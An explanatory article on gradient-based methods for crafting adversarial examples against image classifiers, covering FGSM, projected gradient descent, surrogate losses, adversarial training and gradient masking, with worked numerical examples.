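# Gradient-ascent and surrogate-objective methods for generating adversarial examples

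## The problem that both families solve

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but gives a different label to a copy whose pixels differ by amounts no viewer would notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that they could make such a copy for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random changes are much less effective. In their experiments on handwritten digits, crafted changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise more than ten times as large made the digits hard for a person to read, but the network still labelled 51% of them correctly.

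The attacker has to compute the change to the image, and two families of methods do this. The loss-ascent family takes steps along a gradient to raise the network's loss (the number that training reduces), while keeping the change within a fixed size limit. The surrogate-objective family minimises the sum of the size of the change and a smooth substitute for the condition that the network is wrong. Both families consist of per-instance methods, which run a new computation for every image. The alternative is to train a second network once and use it to generate adversarial examples on demand.

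### From pixels to a label

Let $x$ be an image, a list of $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and let $y$ be its correct label. The network computes one score for each class. These scores are the logits, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write them $Z(x)_i$. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

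People read $p_i$ as the probability that the image belongs to class $i$. Softmax preserves order, so the predicted label $C(x)$ is the class with the largest logit. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is positive when the network classifies the image correctly and negative when it doesn't.

Networks of this kind usually learn by lowering the cross-entropy loss. For a single image with one correct label, the loss is $L(x, y) = -\log p_y$, which is near zero when the network gives the correct class a probability near 1 and grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training uses the derivatives of $L$ with respect to the network's weights. An attacker holds the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the pixels instead. This gives the input gradient, which has one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel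 got brighter. Computing it requires very little extra machinery. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) points out that the back-propagation algorithm used in training also computes derivatives with respect to the input.

Computing that gradient requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights. Researchers deliberately make this assumption, which favours the attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, tie it to Kerckhoffs' principle, the security rule that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. They add that robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but that the converse does not hold.

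In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and needs $C(x') = t$ for the altered image $x'$. In an untargeted attack, any wrong class will do. Carlini and Wagner treat the untargeted version as a more efficient but often less accurate way of running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Some papers require that the network label the original image correctly, and others do not. If a classifier is 80% accurate, an untargeted attack needs no change on the other 20% of images, and including those zeros lowers the average distance.

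### Measuring the size of a change

Write $\delta$ for the change, so that $x' = x + \delta$. Three measures of its size dominate the literature:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that changed, however much each one moved.
- $L_2$ is ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, $\max_i |\delta_i|$.

A change of $(0.3, -0.4, 0)$ to a three-pixel image therefore has size 2, 0.5 or 0.4, depending on the measure. All three measures belong to a family of norms written $\|\delta\|_p$. None of them matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner decline to say which is best. Carlini and colleagues call this way of constraining an attacker highly limited and a poor match for real threats, but they defend it because it is precise enough for principled work.

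Whichever norm the attacker uses, $x + \delta$ must also satisfy the box constraint, which requires every entry to stay between 0 and 1 because a pixel cannot be darker than black or brighter than white.

### Two optimisation problems

A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit, the budget $\epsilon$, and looks for the most damaging change within it:

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

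In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) centre their theory on this maximisation. They treat it as the problem of attacking a network and nest it inside a second problem, which is to choose weights that keep the maximum low.

A minimum-distance attack sets no limit and looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \ne y, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

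For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $C(x+\delta) = t$. Szegedy and colleagues posed the targeted version, with the $L_2$ norm, in the paper that named the phenomenon. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) still uses the distinction, sorting attacks by which of the two problems they address.

The two problems would be equivalent if the first maximised the 0–1 error, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right, instead of the loss. A successful change would then exist within budget $\epsilon$ exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than $\epsilon$, so the minimum distance for an image would determine the answer at every budget, and vice versa. Maximising the loss breaks this equivalence because a high maximum loss does not by itself show whether the label changed. Carlini and colleagues list both worst-case loss within a budget and average minimum distance as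 accepted definitions of robustness.

Gradient methods cannot solve either problem exactly for a deep network of realistic size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the minimum-distance problem has no closed-form solution and that each solver returns only an upper bound. If an attack succeeds at distance 0.3, the smallest successful change is at most 0.3, but a failed attack does not establish any bound.

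### Why the error gives gradient descent nothing to follow

When a network labels an image correctly and the image is not on the boundary between two classes, a small enough change to any one pixel leaves the label the same, so the 0–1 error stays at 0. Every derivative of the error is therefore zero. This is true everywhere except on the boundaries between classes, where the error jumps and has no derivative. Gradient methods use the derivatives to set the direction of each step, and some also use them to set its size, so a gradient search on the 0–1 error never leaves its starting point.

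The condition $C(x+\delta) \ne y$ in the minimum-distance problem has the same defect. It is a yes-or-no test, and the result is "no" both for a change that nearly works and for one that achieves nothing. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason that gradient descent cannot solve the problem directly. In both problems, an attacker needs a surrogate objective, a function that gradient methods can optimise in place of the discontinuous condition "the network is wrong". The fixed-budget problem as written above already uses cross-entropy as the surrogate. For the minimum-distance problem, Carlini and Wagner look for a function $f$ that is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. They then add $c \cdot f(x+\delta)$ to the distance, where the penalty weight $c$ sets how much success counts relative to the size of the change.

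Cross-entropy is a natural choice because the network was trained on it, but the reason for using it in training does not apply to attacks. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the 0–1 error. Minimizing it during training therefore limits the error, but an attacker maximizes it, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee a higher error.

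Their counterexample is easy to check with ten classes. Suppose the attacker can reach two altered images, A and B. On A, the network gives the correct class probability 0.11, one wrong class 0.09, and the other eight 0.10 each. On B, it gives the correct class 0.49, one wrong class 0.51, and the rest 0. Cross-entropy is about 2.21 on A and 0.71 on B, so an attacker who maximises it chooses A. But only B fools the network, because the correct class still has the highest probability on A. Cases this extreme may be rare in real networks, but the example shows that even a perfect solution of the cross-entropy problem can miss an adversarial example when one exists.

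### The division of 2017, and where it is loose

An early description of the two families appears in the abstract of *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (Baluja and Fischer, 2017), which contrasts its own proposal, a trained generator, with earlier methods. Those methods either compute gradients with respect to the image pixels or solve an optimisation problem on the image pixels.

The label is useful, but it is a poor definition. L-BFGS and Adam, the optimisers that Baluja and Fischer have in mind, are gradient methods that need derivatives at every step. A step along the input gradient is also an attempt to solve an optimisation problem, which is how Mądry and colleagues describe the simplest such attack. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) attribute what the methods have in common to the chain rule. The gradient of any loss with respect to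 the pixels is the product of the sensitivity of the loss to the network's outputs and the sensitivity of those outputs to the pixels. Changing the loss function changes only the first factor.

The use of a surrogate can't separate the families either, since cross-entropy is also a surrogate for error. In their introduction, Baluja and Fischer drop the two-way split within a page and sort methods into three groups: slow and powerful optimisers, single gradient steps, and repeated gradient steps. They present all three as ways to solve the minimum-distance problem, although the single-step method works within a given budget and doesn't look for the smallest change.

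The labels conflate three separate choices that an attacker has to make. The first is which function to optimise. The second is how to control the size of the change to the input. *DASH* (2025) describes the main options as a hard limit that the change may never exceed and a soft penalty that grows with the size of the change. The third is which optimiser to use, meaning the rule that turns gradients into steps. Four well-known attacks and one hybrid show how these choices combine.

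| Attack | Function | Treatment of size | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Cross-entropy | Hard limit | One step |
| Projected gradient descent | Cross-entropy | Hard limit | Repeated steps |
| L-BFGS attack | Usually cross-entropy | Penalty | L-BFGS |
| Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack | Difference of logits | Penalty | Adam |
| Hybrid run by Mądry and colleagues | Difference of logits | Hard limit | Repeated steps |

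The hybrid takes its function from one family and everything else from the other. Mądry and colleagues ran it against a digit classifier they had trained to resist attack. With 40 steps, it left the network 94.0% accurate, against 93.2% for projected gradient descent with the same number of steps. These figures show that the function can be swapped, but they are close and come from one hardened network, so they are weak evidence of which function is better in general.

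Later work swapped components systematically. Sheatsley and colleagues broke well-known attacks down into four loss functions, three ways of reweighting the gradient, three norms, four optimisers and two optional features, then recombined them into 576 attacks, 568 of them previously unexplored. *HO-FMN* (2024) treats the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule of a single minimum-distance attack as settings to tune. The family names remain useful for the original methods, whose components were introduced together. A claim that one family beats the other is harder to interpret, because a difference in results could come from any of the three choices.

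A surrogate objective is a function. Many papers also speak of a "surrogate model", which is a second network, with its own weights, that the attacker works on when the real target is out of reach. "Substitute model" is the clearer name, and Carlini and Wagner use it for a network that an attacker trains by querying the target. An attacker may use both at once, raising cross-entropy on a substitute model and hoping that the result will transfer, meaning that it will also fool the target.

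### A linear example with exact answers

For a linear classifier both problems have exact solutions, which makes it a good yardstick for the methods. Take images with three pixels and only two classes. Let the logit of the correct class be

$$m(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - 0.9$$

and let the other logit be 0, so that $m$ is also the margin. At $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ the margin is $1 - 0.5 + 1 - 0.9 = 0.6$, and the classifier is right. Softmax gives the correct class a probability of about 0.646, for a cross-entropy of about 0.437. With two classes the cross-entropy equals $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, which rises whenever the margin falls, so the trap in the ten-class example cannot arise here.

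A change $\delta$ moves the margin by $2\delta_1 - \delta_2 + 2\delta_3$. The attacker has to bring it down by 0.6.

Under an $L_\infty$ budget, each pixel may move by up to $\epsilon$, independently of the others. The attacker lowers the margin most by moving every pixel the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that reduces it, so $x_1$ and $x_3$ go down and $x_2$ goes up. The margin then falls by $2\epsilon + \epsilon + 2\epsilon = 5\epsilon$. Setting $5\epsilon = 0.6$ gives $\epsilon = 0.12$ and the altered image $(0.38, 0.62, 0.38)$, whose margin is zero.

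Under $L_2$ the limit applies to the length of the whole change, so the most effective change alters pixels with larger weights (in magnitude) more. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length $r$ can lower the margin by at most $r$ times the length of the weight vector $(2, -1, 2)$, which is $\sqrt{4+1+4} = 3$. The change achieves this maximum when it points opposite to the weight vector. Setting $3r = 0.6$ gives $r = 0.20$, with $\delta \approx (-0.133, 0.067, -0.133)$.

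At perturbation sizes of exactly 0.12 and 0.20, the two logits tie, and anything larger changes the label. Both thresholds come from dividing the margin by the size of the weights, measured in the dual of the attacker's norm. The dual of $L_2$ is $L_2$ itself, and the dual of $L_\infty$ is $L_1$, the sum of absolute values. Sheatsley and colleagues give this rule in general form for DeepFool, an attack that treats the network as linear around the current image.

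Each solution is smallest only under its own norm. The $L_\infty$ solution has an $L_2$ length of $\sqrt{3} \times 0.12 \approx 0.208$, longer than necessary, and the $L_2$ solution moves two pixels by 0.133, more than 0.12. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses the same factor, the square root of the number of input values, to set comparable budgets in the two norms. Here that would convert an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.12 into an $L_2$ budget of 0.208, slightly more than an $L_2$ attacker needs.

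Under $L_0$, changing a single pixel is enough. Lowering $x_1$ from 0.5 to 0.2 removes the whole margin, and so does lowering $x_3$ by the same amount. Changing $x_2$ alone is not enough, because it would have to rise to 1.1 and the box constraint limits it to 1.

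## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

On a linear classifier, the most damaging $L_\infty$ change moves every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that lowers the margin. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) applied this rule to deep networks by approximating the loss as linear near the image. Its fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one input gradient and takes one step, so it needs the least computation of any loss-ascent attack.

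### Deriving the step

Let $g = \nabla_x L(x, y)$ be the input gradient at the original image. For a small change $\delta$, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker cannot affect $L(x,y)$, so only the sum matters. Under an $L_\infty$ budget the pixels move independently, so the sum is largest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$. This gives the method:

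$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

The predicted rise in the loss is $\epsilon \|g\|_1$, the budget times the sum of the absolute derivatives. A pixel with a small derivative moves as far as one with a large derivative, because under $L_\infty$ moving one pixel doesn't reduce how far the others can move.

An $L_2$ budget makes the pixels compete for a shared length. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best direction is then the gradient itself, scaled to length $\epsilon$:

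$$x' = x + \epsilon \frac{\nabla_x L(x, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x, y)\|_2}$$

The predicted rise is now $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived both steps from one formula that covers every $L_p$ norm. An $L_1$ budget, at the opposite extreme from $L_\infty$, limits the sum of the absolute changes, so the largest predicted rise comes from changing only the pixel with the largest derivative. Lyu et al. also magnified some $L_2$ changes to handwritten digits tenfold and found that a few made visual sense, making a 3 look more like an 8 and a 6 more like a 5.

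*Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that the sign step and the normalised step each come within an error of order $\epsilon^2$ of the best possible change. This bound is reassuring for a smooth loss and a tiny budget, but it is not very informative for a large budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) shows that the best change satisfies the same formula as the single step, except that the gradient has to come from the altered image, which the attacker doesn't have yet. FGSM uses the gradient at the original image instead.

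The box constraint still applies, so implementations usually clip the result to the valid range. The *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018) describes clipping as an option in the library. Under $L_\infty$, the clipped step still maximises the linear term, because both limits apply to each pixel separately. Clipping under $L_2$ wastes some of the budget, which could have gone to other pixels.

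For a targeted attack, the attacker lowers the loss of the chosen wrong class $t$, and the sign in front of the step changes:

$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, t))$$

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) often set $t$ to the class with the lowest predicted probability. Several of the best-known measurements discussed below use this variant, called the least-likely-class step.

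### The step on the three-pixel classifier

The linear classifier from the previous section has margin $m(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 2x_3 - 0.9$, which is 0.6 at $x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. Its cross-entropy is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$. Differentiating with respect to the pixels gives

$$g = -\frac{1}{1+e^{0.6}}\,(2, -1, 2) \approx (-0.709,\; 0.354,\; -0.709)$$

The signs are $(-1, +1, -1)$, so the step darkens the first and third pixels and brightens the second.

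With $\epsilon = 0.10$ the altered image is $(0.40, 0.60, 0.40)$. Its margin is $0.8 - 0.6 + 0.8 - 0.9 = 0.10$, which is still positive, so the attack fails. With $\epsilon = 0.15$ the image is $(0.35, 0.65, 0.35)$, the margin is $-0.15$, and the attack succeeds. The $L_2$ length of this change is $\sqrt{3} \times 0.15 \approx 0.26$, while an $L_2$ attacker needs only 0.20. The change is also larger than necessary in the $L_\infty$ norm, where anything above 0.12 would succeed, because FGSM always uses the full $\epsilon$ rather than the smallest change that works.

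The $L_2$ step points opposite to the weights, like the exact $L_2$ solution, and succeeds once its length exceeds 0.20. With two classes, the targeted form gives the same step, because lowering the loss of the wrong class moves the input in the same direction as raising the loss of the right one.

The loss is curved even for this classifier. The linear prediction for $\epsilon = 0.15$ is a loss of $0.437 + 0.15 \times 1.772 \approx 0.70$, and the true value is 0.77. The step is still the best one available despite this error, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is exact for logistic regression in general. In their test, a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error had 99% error after a step of 0.25.

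Theorists still rely on the exact worst case for linear models. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) use it to replace the attacker's maximisation with a penalty, subtracting the budget times a norm of the weights from the margin.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues based the method on their explanation of why adversarial examples exist. They argued that linear behaviour is enough to produce such examples when the input has many dimensions. Earlier researchers had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

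If a linear unit has $n$ inputs and weights $w$, adding $\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(w)$ to its input raises its output by $\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, which equals $\epsilon a n$ when the average absolute weight is $a$. No single input changes by more than $\epsilon$, but the effect on the output grows in proportion to the number of inputs. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $a = 0.1$, the output rises by 0.01 for ten inputs and by 150 for 150,000 inputs, about the number in a small colour photograph.

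Random noise of the same size doesn't have this effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. If every weight has absolute value $a$ and each input moves by $\epsilon$ up or down at random, the typical change in the output is $\epsilon a \sqrt{n}$. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the aligned change moves the output 28 times as far. This accounts for the contrast Szegedy and colleagues found between crafted changes and much larger noise.

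This argument depends on the average weight staying fixed as the input grows. If the weights instead shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, the effect of the aligned change grows more slowly, like $\sqrt{n}$, but still without limit, while the effect of noise stays constant.

Extending this from one linear unit to a deep network is a hypothesis. Goodfellow and colleagues support it by pointing out that designers make networks behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Popular units such as the rectified linear unit are piecewise linear, and older sigmoid units are tuned to operate mostly in their near-linear range. Goodfellow and colleagues also tracked one network's logits on one digit while varying $\epsilon$ along the FGSM direction, and the logits changed in conspicuously straight segments. By contrast, FGSM gave a radial basis function network, whose response falls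 away from a central point and is far from linear, a 55.4% error rate, but the network's average confidence on its mistakes was only 1.2%.

### The original results and their settings

Goodfellow and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, for their main experiments. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, a shallow softmax classifier (a linear model followed by softmax) misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, a deep network made of piecewise linear units, misclassified 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%.

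A budget of 0.25 is large. Szegedy and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a different, small network to zero with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. The justification for 0.25 is that MNIST digits are essentially black and white, with each pixel meaning "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read the altered digits easily.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the adversarial images at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. The experimenters had preprocessed the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this $\epsilon$ was about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of a 0-to-1 pixel range.

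The best-known result involves a single image, which GoogLeNet, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, correctly labelled a panda. After a step of $\epsilon = 0.007$, the network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. The 0.007 is the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, converted to GoogLeNet's input scale. On a scale from 0 to 1 it would be $1/255$, or about 0.004. The example shows that a step this small can work, but we can't tell from one image how often it does.

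Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM on ImageNet with a later network, Inception v3. The network misclassified about 63% to 69% of the images for budgets between 2 and 32 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Repeating the least-likely-class step with small step sizes fooled the network on more than 99% of images.

### When the loss curves

The range from 63% to 69% is strikingly narrow, given that the budget grows sixteenfold between its ends. If the loss were linear over that distance, the increase in loss would grow sixteenfold too. The least-likely-class step even became weaker as it got longer, leaving Inception v3 27.2% accurate at a budget of 8 and 29.5% accurate at 16.

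Curvature can produce this pattern. Suppose that moving a distance $r$ along the chosen direction changes the loss by $2r - 10r^2$. The gradient at the starting point gives only the slope there, which is 2. At $r = 0.05$, the linear prediction is a rise of 0.10, close enough to the true rise of 0.075. The loss peaks at $r = 0.1$. At $r = 0.3$, the prediction is a rise of 0.6, but the loss has fallen by 0.3 from its starting value, and the altered image is easier for the network to classify than the original. A single full-budget step overshoots the peak, but an attacker who takes several short steps can recompute the gradient along the way.

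The linear explanation therefore holds only over a limited range. Networks are linear enough that one step often fools them, but their curvature makes that step much weaker than the best attack within the same perturbation budget. A failed FGSM attack is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe.

### Training against a single step

Cheap adversarial examples make it practical to train on them. Szegedy and colleagues had already tried this with their own attack, but each example was expensive to compute. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new FGSM examples throughout training, always against the current weights, and minimised the average of the ordinary loss and the loss on the altered images:

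$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L\big(x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)),\, y\big)$$

On MNIST, adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It also reduced error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and to an average of 0.782% with a larger network and a different stopping rule. Networks trained instead on two kinds of random noise with the same maximum size still had 86.2% and 90.4% error on FGSM examples.

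In the same experiment, adversarial examples computed on the original, undefended network caused 19.6% error on the newly trained network, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples computed with that network's own gradient. This suggests a problem, because an attacker with full access to a network ought to do better than one who works on a different network.

Experiments at a larger scale showed that training on single-step adversarial examples gave little protection against repeated steps. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on examples made with one least-likely-class step. At a budget of 16, its accuracy against that same attack rose from 29.5% to 73.9%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than one point. Its accuracy against repeated least-likely-class steps with the same budget was only 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for the standard network. Its accuracy against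 repeated untargeted steps was 23.2%, slightly below the standard network's 25.9%.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained how this can happen. A network can reach a low loss on single-step examples by becoming robust, so that no change within the budget raises the loss much. The loss can also be low because the loss surface bends so sharply around the training images that the gradient there no longer points towards the damaging changes. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes, since it measures the loss only at the point where the single step lands. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, the general name for defences that hide useful gradients from the attacker but leave the adversarial examples in place.

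They tested for masking in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. On a standard Inception v3, the changes from a single-step and a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. On Kurakin and colleagues' network, it was 0.02. The gradient's average norm rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the gradient had not vanished, but it predicted the loss farther from the input poorly. Examples made on another, undefended network also caused more errors (36.3%) than single-step examples made on the network itself (26.6%). The same reversal had appeared more weakly on MNIST.

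An effect called label leaking can also make accuracy under single-step attacks misleadingly high. When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM both to train a network and to test it, the network was 76.6% accurate on clean images and 87.0% accurate on attacked ones at a budget of 16. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a simple, predictable step, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. In their experiments the effect vanished when the attack did not use the correct label, so they recommended using the network's predicted label instead.

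Label leaking may not fully explain the effect. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same gain in accuracy without using correct labels, and suggests that the step lowers the loss over a certain range of step sizes. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also describes training examples whose loss falls when the attack should raise it, as happens with the curved loss above at $r = 0.3$. Whatever the cause, the effect hardly changes the original MNIST result. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined that classifier and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, far too few to explain a drop from 89.4% to 17.9%.

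### A random step before the gradient step

If the misleading curvature sits close to the image, an attacker can move away from the image before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues spend part of the budget, $\alpha$, on a random step and the rest on a gradient step:

$$x_r = x + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(z), \qquad x' = x_r + (\epsilon - \alpha) \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_{x_r} L(x_r, y))$$

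Here $z$ is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution, so each pixel first moves by $\alpha$ up or down with equal probability. The two parts together move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, and the attack still needs only one gradient.

A random step weakens the attack on a linear classifier. In the three-pixel example with $\epsilon = 0.15$ and $\alpha = 0.075$, the gradient step alone lowers the margin from 0.6 to 0.225. The random step has eight equally likely outcomes, of which one flips the label, one produces a tie and six fail, whereas plain FGSM always succeeds. If a random step helps on a real network, the loss near the image must be far from linear.

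It did help. The table gives error rates on 10,000 ImageNet images for least-likely-class steps with a budget of 16/256. In the middle column, half of that budget is random.

| Network | One step | Random step, then one step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 69.6% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, trained on single steps | 26.6% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, standard | 50.7% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
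| Inception-ResNet v2, trained on single steps | 21.4% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The trained Inception v3 looked almost safe against one gradient step, but it failed on nearly two thirds of the images when the attacker added a random start. Adding the random start worked better than adding a second gradient step, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this network's local gradients are worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples. That conclusion does not fit the other trained network, Inception-ResNet v2, on which two gradient steps were the stronger attack.

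The gains on undefended networks also varied more than the table shows. On MNIST, the random start raised the error of one small standard network from 64.7% to 69.7%, made no difference to another, and lowered a third from 75.7% to 74.1%. It had its largest effects on networks trained on FGSM examples, where masking would weaken the plain step most. The error of one such network rose from 4.3% to 40.6%.

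Training on the randomised step did not remove the problem. Tramèr and colleagues trained a network this way on MNIST, and it had more than 90% accuracy against the randomised step but 18.0% against 20 repeated steps. *Fast is better than free* (2020) had more success with a version that draws the random start uniformly from a range and then takes a full gradient step of $\epsilon$. In its MNIST tests of every combination of start and step size, the uniform start brought most of the improvement, and the full step alone did not seem to help. N-FGSM, a later variant included in the survey of fast training methods in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), draws the noise from a range wider than the budget.

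These variants try to prevent a failure now called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes it as a sudden fall to 0% robustness against multi-step attacks within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while robustness to FGSM rises sharply. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, closely tracked one such collapse in a network training on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and a budget of 8/255. In a single epoch, the network's accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, but it continued to resist FGSM.

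Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, the cosine similarity between the FGSM direction and the ten-step direction dropped from 0.82 to 0.00, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. Moving the weights in a straight line from a robust average to their collapsed values changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the network's robustness. These measurements come from a single-author preprint and cover one architecture, but they fit the account by Tramèr and colleagues well, because the training loss hardly differs between a robust network and one with a useless gradient. A few extra gradient steps did not reveal the difference either. After the collapse, the network still had 86% accuracy against a three-step attack with steps of 2/255, but the ten-step attack broke it.

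## Repeated gradient steps inside a fixed budget

FGSM crosses the whole budget in one step. An attacker with more computing time can take a series of short steps, recomputing the gradient after each one. Whenever a step leaves the permitted region, the attacker moves the image back to the nearest point inside it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the best-known attack of this kind. It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

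### The algorithm

The attacker fixes a budget $\epsilon$, a step size $\alpha$ and a number of steps $K$, and then does the following:

1. Choose a starting point $x_0$, either the original image $x$ or a random valid image within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current point, $g_k = \nabla_x L(x_k, y)$.
3. Take a step, to $x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_k)$ under an $L_\infty$ budget or to $x_k + \alpha\, g_k / \|g_k\|_2$ under an $L_2$ budget.
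4. Project the result onto the budget by replacing it with the nearest point whose distance from $x$ is at most $\epsilon$.
5. Clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Store the new image if it is better than every earlier one, and go back to line 2 until $K$ steps are complete.
7. Return the stored image, or first repeat the procedure from new random starting points.

The projection in line 4 is simple for both norms. Suppose the steps so far add up to a change of $(0.3, -0.4, 0)$ and the budget is 0.25. Under $L_\infty$, the attacker clips each pixel's change to between $-0.25$ and $0.25$, which gives $(0.25, -0.25, 0)$. Under $L_2$, the change has length 0.5, so the attacker halves it to $(0.15, -0.2, 0)$, which keeps its direction.

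Under $L_\infty$, lines 4 and 5 together find the nearest image that satisfies both limits, because each limit is an interval for each pixel. Under $L_2$, the clipped image still satisfies both limits, since clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, but it may not be the nearest image that does.

"Better" in line 6 can mean a higher loss or a misclassification. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives general pseudocode that uses the surrogate loss to set the direction of each step and the 0–1 error to choose which image to keep. The attack can then stop at the first image the network misclassifies.

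### A curved case in one dimension

Take a two-class network and let the attacker change a single pixel, which starts at 0.5. When the pixel changes by $d$, the margin is

$$m(d) = 0.1 - 2d + 6d^2$$

and the budget is 0.3. With two classes the cross-entropy rises whenever the margin falls, so each step moves $d$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. The slope of the margin is $-2 + 12d$. At the start it is $-2$, so the first step brightens the pixel.

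FGSM goes straight to $d = 0.3$. The linear approximation predicts a margin of $0.1 - 0.6 = -0.5$ there, which would make the attack succeed, but the true margin is $0.1 - 0.6 + 0.54 = 0.04$, so it fails. The network is wrong only for $d$ between about 0.061 and 0.272, and the full step overshoots that interval.

With steps of 0.05, the first step gives a margin of 0.015 and the second gives $-0.04$, so the attack succeeds at $d = 0.10$, a third of the budget. If it continues, it reaches $-0.065$ at $d = 0.15$ and $-0.06$ at $d = 0.20$. The slope is positive at 0.20, so the attack steps back to 0.15 and then keeps alternating between these two points, which lie on either side of the minimum at $d = 1/6$. Storing the best image matters even here, because the last image depends on whether $K$ is odd or even.

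### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the repeated step as the basic iterative method. It starts at the original image and applies

$$x_{k+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k, y))\}$$

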